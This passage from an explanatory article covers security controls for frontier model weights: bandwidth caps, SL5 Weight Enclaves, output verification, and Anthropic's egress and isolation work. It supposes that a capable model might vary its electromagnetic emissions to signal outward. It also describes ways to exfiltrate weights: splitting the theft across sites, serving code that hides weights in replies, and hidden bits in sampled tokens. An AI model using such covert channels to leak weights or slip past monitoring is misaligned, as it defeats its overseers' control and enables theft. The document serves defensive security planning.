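| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 290 days | 29 days |

The limit should therefore apply to all copies of the weights together. If a developer limited each of 100 sites to ten kilobytes per second, stealing the weights through one site would take years. But an attacker who exploited the same flaw at every site could take a different part of the weights from each and finish in 11.6 days, even without rounding the weights.

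Some leaks don't pass through the network. A person could carry a terabyte out on a small disk. Thiergart and colleagues also consider electromagnetic emissions, which a capable model might be able to vary deliberately to send a signal. They require shielded racks for systems in Weight Enclaves that process protected models. The racks must weaken these emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

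### How much room the answers need

A low limit also restricts the service. A token of English text is about four bytes long, so a limit of ten kilobytes per second allows 2,500 tokens per second, enough for only 50 people at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. One megabyte per second would be enough for 5,000 people, but a popular chatbot has many more. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that owners otherwise need different controls.

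An SL5 facility would mainly run models for a laboratory's own research, which makes a low limit easier to accept. Thiergart and colleagues suggest staying within it by putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, combining results before sending them, or removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. If nine tenths of the tokens were reasoning, removing them would let the same connection carry ten times as many answers. The protected model could also send out only a plan for an experiment and leave the detailed work to less capable models outside.

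Malicious serving code could still hide weights in the permitted traffic. An accomplice would send ordinary requests, and the code would reply with pieces of the weights instead of answers, so the amount of traffic would look normal.

One way to catch this is to check that each output came from the model. Anthropic has built a prototype that does so on its live service. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes its purpose as detecting attackers who secretly modify a model after training. The prototype should also expose replies that contain raw weights, because the model would not have produced them. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare and harmless error.

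Such a check would leave a smaller channel open. Models usually pick at random among several plausible next words, and malicious code could use some of those choices to encode hidden data. At one hidden bit per token, leaking a terabyte would take eight trillion tokens. Under a limit of one megabyte per second, sending that many tokens would take about a year, compared with 11.6 days to send the terabyte directly.

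### What Anthropic has done

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker would struggle to take the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much of its systems. The work had already helped Anthropic understand what data was leaving and why, which makes unusual traffic easier to recognize.

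Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that the controls make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It also listed technical restrictions that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. Anthropic did not intend its protections at that level to stop states with new attack methods, or insiders who could get access to systems that process weights. Anthropic has not published its limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

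Anthropic's view of stronger isolation changed during 2026, according to the updates in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into the physical security that such environments would need. The plan is encouraging, but prototypes for measuring productivity don't show how well the isolation would withstand an attack.

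### Weight Enclaves and the cost to training

The SL5 draft makes limits on outbound data a central requirement. Each Weight Enclave must be in a single building, and hardware, not software, must enforce the limit at its boundary. Thiergart and colleagues call the limit a "hard cap" that should hold even if every other control fails and nobody notices the attack. They don't give a number because the right limit depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

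Two enclaves are not allowed to have a direct network connection. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks under physical guard. This could be a serious obstacle for training, but it is only an inconvenience for inference, since a developer can deliver a finished model to each site once.

Developers sometimes want to train one model in several data centers, which have to exchange updates to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of updates at two bytes each is two terabytes, which would take 23 days to send at one megabyte per second. Ordinary training may exchange updates every few seconds. A courier who carried one set of updates on disks each day would move 23 times as much data as that connection, but the data centers would have to train for a whole day between exchanges.

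Thiergart and colleagues offer daily exchanges by disk as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. They accept that their rules may make training across several sites infeasible. They also aren't sure that the alternative, a fast encrypted link between distant sites, can be made safe against a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. A laboratory that wants SL5 protection during training may therefore need to fit the whole training run into one building, and would have to know this before choosing where to build.
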